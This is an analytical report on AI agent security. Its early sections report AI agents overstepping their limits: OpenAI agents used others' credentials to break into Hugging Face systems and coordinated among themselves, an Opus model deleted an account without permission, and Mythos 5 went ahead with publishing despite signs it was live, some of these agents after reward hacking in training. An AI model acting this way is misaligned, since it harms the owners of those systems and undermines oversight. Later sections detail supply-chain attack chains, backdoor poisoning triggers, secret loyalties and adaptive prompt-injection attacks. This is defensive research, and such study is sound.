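An integrity attack in the narrow sense needs an attacker, but no person at OpenAI or Anthropic intended any of these break-ins. They might not count as security issues under the Brookings test, which requires intent.

It makes sense to call the changes OpenAI's agents made to Hugging Face's systems integrity attacks, whether or not a language model can intend something as a person does. The agents used other people's credentials to make the changes, and many had written that this was outside their task. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and had to replace stolen credentials just as it would have after a human break-in. It also makes sense to call the malicious package on PyPI an integrity attack.

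Opus 4.7's deletion of a user account is harder to classify. When asked, the model usually answered that it had permission to be there. The company had given none, so the deletion was unauthorised, but it looks more like a serious mistake than an attack. The broad sense of integrity covers this case too, because it includes mistakes.

### Misjudgement, recklessness or loose permissions?

An agent may misuse credentials because it misunderstands what it is allowed to do, because it continues despite knowing that it could cause harm, or because it has access to too much. Experimenters can help separate these explanations by changing one thing and running the agent again. Correcting a misunderstanding should stop an agent that was acting on it, but a reckless agent will often continue. Narrower permissions should limit the damage in either case.

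Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.7, restarting it from points in the original incident with different information.

| Information added | Reruns in which the model used the real company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already recognised that it was. Evidence about permission made a large difference, and most of the remaining activity after the notice was only reading. This suggests careless misjudgement. The model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns, but when researchers asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that its actions were not allowed.

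Mythos 5 looks more reckless. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing its package. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the signs. An explicit statement that the site was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing there, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated site to use instead.

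The timing of an instruction also mattered. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A rule given once at the start of a long job may therefore have much less effect by the time the agent finds a stray password.

Impossible tasks seem to make recklessness worse. According to OpenAI, ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Anthropic's research model behaved much better when researchers told it that it could end a broken exercise without penalty. In every rerun, it ended the exercise within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

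Training may explain why the agents were so reluctant to stop. OpenAI found that some of its agents had earned rewards in training for copying hidden answers or exploring systems they were not supposed to use. It also found that this behaviour became more common as training continued. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure, and another without them. It released the second, which its employees found more usable, and now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents did not cover training, although The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish how training gives rise to an agent's motives.

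Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. But access doesn't explain why a model misuses it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Instructions and surrounding software also matter. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use.

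An agent's own explanation of why it misused a credential is weak evidence, since Anthropic's models gave different answers depending on how researchers phrased the question. A better test is to rerun the agent from the moment it found the credential, but tell it whose credential it is and what harm using it could cause. If the agent then asks before acting, it probably misjudged the situation the first time. If it uses the credential anyway, it was more likely reckless.

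## What if the model or the software around it has been tampered with?

You can learn about an agent's judgement by rerunning it only if its model and software are the ones their developers meant to release. In 2026, attackers repeatedly altered software that companies use to run AI agents. Researchers also showed that outsiders could plant hidden behaviour in a small model by writing some of its training text.

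### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is free software that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one connection. A company can run it as a gateway, which is a server that stores the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers and uses the right key for each request. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026, using a different method each time.

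The March attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's automated release jobs ran Trivy, so a tampered copy could reach the credentials those jobs used. PyPI's security team found that attackers had stolen a publishing token this way, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum. The attackers then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what these versions searched for, including cloud keys, database passwords and secrets in a machine's environment variables.

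The security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock later claimed that the thieves had collected credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, as TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported in August. The researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys and found that they still worked almost five months after the theft.

After March, LiteLLM isolated its release process and began signing the ready-to-run copies of its software. These measures make it harder to get around the official process, but in October an attacker took control of the process itself. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

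1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running coding agents. Staff removed the file and noted that they needed to revoke the key, but nobody did.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter that system. Its agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes to code, and LiteLLM had given them one that belonged to the owner of its entire GitHub organisation. The attacker copied it.
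3. The attacker used the owner's token to run jobs that extracted two engineers' tokens.
4. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions on the release process, then pointed the process at a malicious copy of the code.
5. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

Approving a release normally required a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to publish more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. Duties were still separated, but this failed because one attacker held two engineers' credentials. Wang points out that anyone with the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway.

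LiteLLM's own process built and signed the malicious version, so its signature was valid, as in the SolarWinds attack. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Many of these may have come from automated systems, and no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by 26 October. But within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

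### Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 17 November, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, explains that each version installed a small file that ran the credential-stealing malware whenever Python started on that machine, even to run a program that didn't use the framework. LiteLLM's October release used the same method.

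The second version could also request new tokens from GitHub for logging in to Microsoft's cloud. A company that stores no long-lived keys would still be vulnerable to this, because the malicious code runs inside a job that is allowed to request a token.

The attacker's choice of destination limited the damage. The code sent everything to a free address on a public website. The address could accept at most 100 requests, and Wiz confirmed that no more than 50 had arrived. Each request could still have contained several working credentials.

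The hijacked versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package match no release in the company's public code, which suggests that someone uploaded them directly to PyPI. As of 22 November, Microsoft had not explained how, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Malicious versions | Credential used | Route to PyPI | Time available there |
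|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Publishing token stolen through Trivy | Direct upload | About 40 minutes |
| 21 October | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | GitHub tokens of the owner and two engineers | Official release process | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 17 November | Agent Framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | Unknown | Probably direct upload | Up to 55 minutes |

### How one theft leads to another

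The March attack shows how one credential theft can lead to another. Attackers tampered with Trivy, which gave them LiteLLM's publishing token. They used the token to alter LiteLLM, and the altered LiteLLM collected more credentials. According to TechRadar, these included publishing tokens, which the thieves could use to alter more packages and steal more credentials.

Whether this cycle grows depends on how many of the stolen publishing tokens the thieves use. If each altered package leads to two more on average, the number of newly altered packages doubles each round. If the average is only half a package, a cycle that starts with one package dies out after about two in all. Owners can leave thieves fewer tokens to use by revoking them quickly, which is why keys that still work after five months are worrying. Not every attack belongs to such a cycle. The October attack on LiteLLM began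 with the company's own mistake. An earlier attack on another Microsoft package, durabletask, did involve a stolen publishing token, but Wiz has not linked it to the Agent Framework attack.

AI gateways are attractive targets because they store many keys. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the October release also took keys for AI providers from the gateway's database, so one infected server could expose every AI account its owner had connected.

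An altered gateway could change the model's answers as well as steal data, because every answer passes through it. For example, it could replace the flour supplier's account number after the model had written the correct one. The published reports of the LiteLLM attacks don't describe anything like this.

### Sabotage, subversion and the evidence for each

Attackers might also tamper with the model itself. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Reviewers can't find tampering by reading the weights, as they might with source code.

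*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides integrity attacks into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from political bias to backdoors to "secret loyalties", where a model schemes for the attacker in many situations without needing a trigger.

| Type of tampering | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Sabotage | A forecast. Banerjee and Aarne think it unlikely until AI matters more to weapons and infrastructure |
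| Political bias | Possible in principle, but Banerjee knows of no successful attack through public training data |
| Backdoor | Researchers have planted them in experiments, and at least one appeared by accident in a released model |
| Secret loyalty | Mostly a forecast, with early experiments on narrow versions |

The best-known suspected attempt to spread bias is Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles in a form that suits AI companies' data collectors. In a preliminary study that Banerjee describes, chatbots repeated the disinformation in only 5% of their answers. They rarely referred to Pravda sites, and when they did, it was mostly on obscure topics with little reliable coverage. A chatbot searching the web for such topics could find those sites even if nobody had tampered with its training.

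The accidental backdoor was in Grok 4, which xAI had trained partly on posts from X. Many of these posts contained prompts that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had written to get models to ignore their safety rules. As a result, typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove Grok's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also say that Pliny removed DeepSeek R1's safeguards by deliberately planting text in public code, and they count this as an attack that has already happened. But their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and Banerjee had earlier written that he knew of no evidence that Pliny was secretly poisoning public code, so the Grok case is safer to cite. The effect in both cases was to remove safeguards, not to misuse credentials.

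### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights).

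They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a long run of random gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Its success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, because the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

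But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and of little use to a thief. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether complex behaviour would need more documents. In a separate experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size, which may be true, but the largest model in the study was far smaller than today's leading ones.

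### From gibberish to commands

A follow-up by Hu, Hu and colleagues in October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed some of these gaps. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time, for example to collect every credential on the machine.

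The researchers tried two triggers. One was a row of ten unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at that company. Most of the successful poisoned text was ordinary-looking prose, such as a note about a software fix, that stated the rule as a fact. This worked much better than imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger.

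With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the success rate rose with the size of the model:

| Model size (parameters) | "anthropic" file path | Unusual characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the shares of test requests on which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command. They also did as well as clean models on tests of ability, so a buyer who ran only such tests would have no reason to suspect them.

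The study shows that this kind of backdoor can survive later training on clean data, but not that 250 documents are enough to create one. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker needed about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, the unusual characters worked on 1.4% of requests, and that result comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rate kept rising with model size, but they had no budget to test this. They also tested only a fixed command. A backdoor that chooses which of the bakery's payments to redirect would be harder to plant, and nobody has shown that it would survive later training equally well.

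### Hidden loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty could work out for itself how to help the attacker, without needing a fixed command. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious long-term threat, but they judged that current models lacked the intelligence, awareness of their situation and independence to do it. That judgement may already be out of date, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July shared credentials and worked together on a plan nobody had given them, although they were not secretly serving an outsider.

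*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tests something more modest, which is closer to a backdoor than to the independent scheming that Banerjee and Aarne describe. Researchers trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to favour a particular person or organisation when a private condition was met, for example by giving dangerous help that they would normally refuse. The trained models did this in 40% to 70% of cases, but each was tested on only 20 cases. An unmodified version of the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70% of the time, so these rates are weak evidence that the training caused the behaviour.

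Banerjee thinks secret loyalties would be most dangerous if developers could reliably train a particular loyalty into a model but outsiders could not prove it was there. He finds both conditions plausible but is fairly unsure.

### What an employee's credentials could reach

Someone who posts poisoned text on the web cannot control whether an AI company collects it, filters it out or trains the behaviour away later. Stolen staff credentials could remove much of this uncertainty, in at least three ways:

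- **Reading the data filters.** In a fictional attack that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers steal several engineers' credentials and study how the company removes suspicious text. They then fill public code with poison that they know will pass. The credentials let them read secrets, and the integrity attack happens outside the company.
- **Changing private training data.** The data for later stages of training is mostly private, and companies may check it less carefully. An intruder with permission to edit it could add poisoned examples directly.
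- **Replacing the finished model.** An intruder with access to the servers that run the model could swap its weights for a poisoned version trained elsewhere. Protecting the training data does nothing to prevent this.

Knowing the filters helps an attacker because even an imperfect filter makes an outsider's work much harder. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an outsider who needs 250 to get through must plant about 250,000. An attacker who knows what the filter misses may need to plant only a few more than 250.

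Poisoned examples may also look harmless. In an experiment that Banerjee describes, Anthropic's researchers told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same underlying model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too, even though a person checking the data would have seen only numbers.

Swapping the model is the easiest of these attacks to detect. The company can record a hash of the approved weights and regularly compare it with a hash of the weights its servers are using. This doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend signed records of how a model was made. At each stage, the company would record the data, the settings and a hash of the resulting weights, and sign the record. An investigator could then trace the released model back through every stage and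 look for an unexplained change.

Complete records would need an enormous amount of storage. An auditor also can't easily check them by repeating the training, since two runs with the same data usually produce slightly different weights. More fundamentally, the records would prove which data the company used, not that the data were harmless. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents would have valid records. The records would also be valid if an intruder had signed them with the company's own key, as LiteLLM's release process signed the malicious version in October.

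Accurate records would still help after an attack. Banerjee suggests running all the training data through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and it would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data. Researchers have already created such a backdoor by training a model on harmless-looking examples from which it generalised to the trigger.

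### One model, many customers' credentials

Suppose 10,000 bakeries use agents built on the same model, and each has given its agent a token for its bank account. If a thief copies one bakery's token, the other 9,999 are unaffected, and the bank can cancel the stolen one. If someone has tampered with the model, all 10,000 agents may be compromised. Replacing the tokens wouldn't help, because the bakeries would give the new ones to the same model.

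The thieves who stole Drift's tokens had to use them from their own computers, which left traces. A tampered model could misuse each token from the place the bank expects, so the request would look normal to the bank. The one advantage of many users sharing a model is that its developer can replace it for everyone at once, after somebody notices the problem.

No one is publicly known to have tampered with a model to misuse its customers' credentials. Banerjee and Aarne think ordinary criminals are unlikely to try, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. Their view is reasonable for models that only give advice, but less convincing for models that can make payments, because one successful backdoor might give an attacker access to thousands of bank accounts.

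### Would testing find the backdoor?

Banerjee doubts that the attack in the 2028 story would succeed. Its backdoor adds security flaws whenever the model recognises American code, which would happen so often that the developer would probably notice before release. An attacker could choose an obscure trigger instead, such as the text "var_47", but then the backdoor would affect only the few projects that contain it.

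If a trigger appears in one of every 1,000 tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 varied tests will almost certainly encounter it. If it appears in one of every 10 million, the chance is about 0.1%, but hardly any customers will encounter it either. Even if a test includes the trigger, the tester might take a subtle security flaw for an ordinary mistake, though they would notice gibberish at once.

A narrow trigger is still useful to an attacker targeting one victim. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger would rarely occur outside the company it names, but it could occur inside it every day without further action by the attacker. Banerjee adds that spies could put an obscure trigger phrase into systems they have already entered.

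The objection is weakest for agents that read messages from strangers. An attacker who has planted an obscure trigger can email it to all 10,000 bakeries instead of waiting for it to occur. Hu and colleagues' unusual characters simulate this kind of delivery, and they worked far less often than the file path, even in the largest model. But sending emails takes little effort, and the attacker can choose which day to send them.

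## Which defences limit the damage, and how well do they work?

The bakery's owner can limit the harm her agent does, even though she can't search its model for a hidden trigger and nobody can guarantee that it will never be fooled by a false email. Each defence works against only some failures, and several popular ones do nothing to stop an agent from misusing its own valid token.

| Defence | Stolen token | Agent misled by an outsider | Agent's own misjudgement | Tampered model or package |
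|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Protects the login, not the token | No help | No help | No help |
| Short-lived token | Shortens the thief's time | No help | No help | Little help, as altered code can take each new token |
| Token bound to a key | Strong, unless the thief also gets the key | No help | No help | Little help, as altered code can use the key |
| Narrow scope | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
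| Broker that holds the secret | Leaves less to steal | Helps only through the broker's own rules | Helps only through the broker's own rules | Hides keys from an altered agent, not from an altered broker |
| Check outside the model | Blocks what the rules forbid | Blocks what the rules forbid | Blocks what the rules forbid | Blocks what the rules forbid, if the check is intact |
| Tracking untrusted data | No help | Strong for actions, weaker for text | Little help | Little help |
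| Human approval of the exact transaction | Strong | Strong, if the person checks the details | Strong, if the person checks the details | Strong, if the approval screen is separate |

### Protecting the login and the token

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The owner keeps control of the private key, usually behind a fingerprint or a PIN. When she logs in to her bank, it sends a random challenge, and her device signs it only if the request comes from the bank's real web address. A copied login page like the one Twitter's hackers built would collect nothing the attackers could use. But a passkey protects only the login, so it doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen token. An agent that works overnight also can't supply a fingerprint, so passkeys mainly protect the people who authorise agents.

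Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. Suppose the agent holds a token that lasts 90 days. A thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average, and for 90 at most. If the bank issues one-hour tokens instead, the average falls to 30 minutes and the maximum to one hour. In October, the LiteLLM attacker took hours to start testing stolen cloud credentials, so one-hour tokens could have expired before the attacker tried them.

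A shorter token lifetime does not protect against a misled agent. The agent needs a valid token whenever it works, so its software collects a new one every hour, or 2,160 over the same 90 days, and the agent can pay a false invoice that arrives in any of those hours. A shorter lifetime also doesn't help when the agent misjudges a task without outside influence. The thief can also keep access for a long time if the software stores a refresh token with the access token, because the thief can copy both.

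Engineers have two standard ways to bind a token to a private key, so that a copy is useless on its own. With mutual TLS, a program proves that it has the key when it connects to the server. With DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), it signs a proof for each request. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested a prototype that ties each token to the identity of the program holding it. A stolen token failed when the attacker used it from elsewhere, but it worked when the attacker could also present the victim program's identity. So a company that binds its tokens still has to protect the keys. Binding also doesn't stop an attacker who misleads an agent into sending a request, because the agent will use the right key.

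### Narrowing what an agent may do

Narrow scope is the only measure applied to credentials themselves that helps with all four failures. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write anywhere on a company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider has no right to delete logs. An agent that could write only to the folders it updates could not have deleted them.

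The Frontier Model Forum describes a broader proposed rule, which is never to give one agent the ability to read private data, read text from strangers and send messages outside the company. An attacker can most easily steal private data through an agent with all three abilities, a combination some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". The rule addresses leaks, and an agent that follows it could still damage records without sending anything outside. The rule would also exclude an ordinary email assistant, unless its owner limited it to trusted senders or approved recipients.

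Another defence is to grant each permission only when a task needs it and withdraw it straight afterwards. This suits one-off jobs better than recurring ones. If the bakery's agent updates a calendar from the mailbox every morning, the owner must either approve access every morning or leave it on.

Scopes also tend to limit each action rather than the total. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and named two main unresolved gaps, which are limits on combined actions and enforcement at the moment an agent uses a tool. If the bakery lets its agent refund up to £20 per customer, 500 false complaints could cost £10,000 without any refund breaking the rule. A daily limit of £100 would cap the loss, but it would also delay honest refunds if a van broke down and ruined ten orders.

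### Keeping the secret away from the model

A broker is a separate program that holds a credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes one for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit there had found 12 API keys in one agent's start-up file, and another agent's stored credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read. The agent now sends a request without a key to the broker, which runs beside it. The broker adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the answer, so the model never receives the key and can't reveal it.

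A misled agent can still send a harmful request through the broker, which will attach a valid key to it. Maiti's broker therefore also restricts where requests may go, how often the agent may send them and how large they may be. These rules would stop an agent from uploading a patient database to an unknown website, but not from putting the wrong account number in a payment to the right bank.

Brokers also gather many keys in one place, and the attacks on LiteLLM showed the danger of someone altering the software that holds them. Keeping the keys together is probably still worthwhile, because a company can guard one small program more closely than a dozen agents that each run whatever commands a model suggests.

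Maiti's design adds only small delays. A sandbox that separates each agent from the rest of the machine adds 2 to 5 milliseconds when the agent opens a connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files takes roughly 20 to 40% longer. Keeping the list of permitted destinations up to date is more work, because large services often change their network addresses and developers ask for exceptions. These findings all come from Maiti's own report.

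### Checks that the model cannot override

Dantuluri and Sundi propose a demanding test for any agent system. Assume that an attacker controls every word the model produces, then ask whether the agent can do anything beyond the authority a person gave it. They derive eight requirements from this test:

- Every agent's authority traces back to a person's approval.
- Each delegation can narrow permissions but never widen them.
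- Tokens work only for the program that received them.
- Tokens expire quickly.
- Keys change automatically.
- A revocation promptly reaches every point that checks tokens.
- A complete log reveals any tampering with it.
- Software outside the model decides what to allow.

Dantuluri and Sundi consider the last requirement the most important, because an attacker who controls the model also controls any decision the model makes. They examined three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, along with the Model Context Protocol. By default, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements. The protocol fully met only the requirement for short-lived tokens and partly met several others. They ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent, and assessed the others by reading code or specifications. Their result for LangGraph agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's independent finding.

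Their own broker, a prototype of about 160 lines, met the test in simulation. It stopped all four kinds of attack they tried and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. In a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent with an ordinary shared token could take all of them. With the broker, it could take 1.5 on average, exactly the actions its task required. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

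The researchers acknowledge that the contrast between 8,100 and 1.5 depends on how they set up the simulation. A larger simulated company would have produced a larger ratio. The researchers did not test the broker with a live model, and both work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. The speed result is more persuasive, because comparing a request with a short list of permissions takes little computation. By contrast, using an AI model to inspect the content of a request takes about 190 milliseconds in VotalAI's commercial product.

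Writing the rules is the harder problem. If a sub-agent's task is to pay one £800 invoice to a named account, the broker can refuse everything else, but if the task is to pay whatever invoices arrive, paying a thief who sends one is within the sub-agent's authority.

### Tracking trusted and untrusted data

A rule for the second case can depend on where the data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. The trust label applies Biba's idea that low-integrity data should not influence high-integrity actions (*SPA*, 2026).

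Suppose the bakery's owner asks her agent to read the latest emails and, if someone requests a meeting, to add it to her calendar. FIDES could handle this as follows:

1. The software fetches the emails, labels their text untrusted and stores it under a name such as "email 1". The main model receives only the name.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether any email requests a meeting. The software accepts only yes or no as an answer.
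3. The main model reads the answer. A malicious email could make the answer wrong, but it can't fit a new instruction into a single yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and time and stores them under another name. The main model passes that name to the calendar tool without reading what it contains.
5. Before the tool runs, a fixed program compares the labels with the rules for that tool.

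The rules can treat parts of a request differently. For example, they may require the recipient of an agent's message, but not its text, to come from a trusted source. For a payment, the bakery could let the agent take the amount from an emailed invoice but require it to take the account number from the owner's list of suppliers.

CaMeL, which a group including Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, goes further in separating planning from reading. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and enforces the security rules. The planning model writes the program before it sees any emails or files, so their contents can't change the plan.

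This also means that the planning model must know the format of every tool's output in advance. Developers have to write descriptions of these formats, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, found them necessary for reasonable performance. The paper describes this work as modest and one-time. That may be true for a fixed set of tools but less so for an agent that keeps acquiring new ones.

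Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 simulated tasks and 36 attacker goals in four settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They compared it with a basic agent that lets the model read everything. Both ran on GPT-4o, with and without the final check of labels against rules. The last four columns give the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

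| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, whichever agent they protected. FIDES preserves more of the agent's usefulness. Costa and colleagues report that it completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both had checks. But a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with the unprotected agent it already has. Compared with that agent, the average share of tasks completed across the four settings fell from about 84% to 50%. A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

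Many of the failures happened because FIDES worked as designed. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Once the agent has read the file, FIDES treats its next decision as untrusted and blocks the payment. This protects against forged bills, but it also stops the agent from paying genuine ones.

The zero in the table also depends on good labels. The researchers marked as untrusted every type of field that AgentDojo's attacks use. A company has to decide which fields to distrust without a list of the attacks it will face.

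Labels also do little to show whether a decision is sensible. In one banking task, the user wanted the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the transaction's description. It had used only trusted data, so it broke no rule. Labels can't guarantee accurate text either. A malicious email might cause the second model to return an empty summary, which the main agent would send on.

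Long tasks also cause what *Sightline* (2026) calls "label creep". When a model produces an answer from ten sources, cautious software gives the answer the labels of all ten, even if only one mattered. As more data becomes untrusted, the agent can do less, much as Biba's programs lost the right to write. *Sightline* estimates which sources contributed to the answer and removes the labels of the rest. In its AgentDojo test, a FIDES-style rule still blocked all 34 attack requests. But the estimate can be wrong, so this method loses some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

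### Do the results hold when attackers adapt?

Many defences that looked excellent at first have failed against serious attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) evaluated 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who tailors the attack to the defence.

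An attacker with fewer resources can also be effective. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write injections and improve them over six rounds. The attacking model received only the success rate of each attempt and was not told which defence it faced. The results below are for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model.

| Defence | How it works | AgentDojo's fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
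|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text that looks like an injection | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspected instructions from text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text that looks like an injection | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent to a plan, with a model judging conflicts | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Filters flag text that resembles an instruction, so an attacker can get past them by making an attack resemble ordinary data. Filters also remove harmless text that the agent needs. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the task completion rate by a quarter to a half on every model.

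Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested. CaMeL tracks where text came from and ignores how it is worded, so rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker if CaMeL's rules are correct. However, it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for each request, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 7.7% of the time. A newer system called ROPE also protected well and reduced task completion only slightly. Some of the same researchers designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

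How the user words a request also matters. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside text decide what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds of request. Progent and DRIFT largely removed this difference, often by allowing the agent only to read during open-ended tasks. That restriction would protect the bakery's owner from a false entry on her list, but it would also stop her agent from doing the genuine tasks.

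These success rates would probably be lower on the newest models, which resist injection much better. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time even against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. AgentDojo can also understate how useful an agent remains under attack. In one example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the injected text replaces the bill that the agent is supposed to pay, so no agent could complete the task, however well it resisted the attack. The FIDES figures in the table above don't have this problem because they come from runs without attacks.

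On this evidence, a business should use filters to reduce the number of attacks and rely on fixed rules for anything that moves money or changes permissions. The rules limit an agent's usefulness less when its work is predictable. An agent that pays known suppliers can probably work within strict limits, while one that handles whatever arrives in a mailbox will often have to stop and ask.

### Asking a person to approve the exact transaction

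When an agent asks a person for approval, the approval is only as reliable as the information the person sees. Suppose the agent is about to pay the flour supplier £800. The bank should send the payee, account number and amount to the owner's phone, and her approval should apply only to that payment. If any of those details change afterwards, the bank should ask again. Bybit's signers lacked this protection and all relied on the same altered page.

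Neither a thief with the agent's token nor a tampered model can give this approval, but the owner can still be deceived. If she has read the same forged email as the agent, she may approve the new account number, so she also needs to phone the supplier to confirm any change of account.

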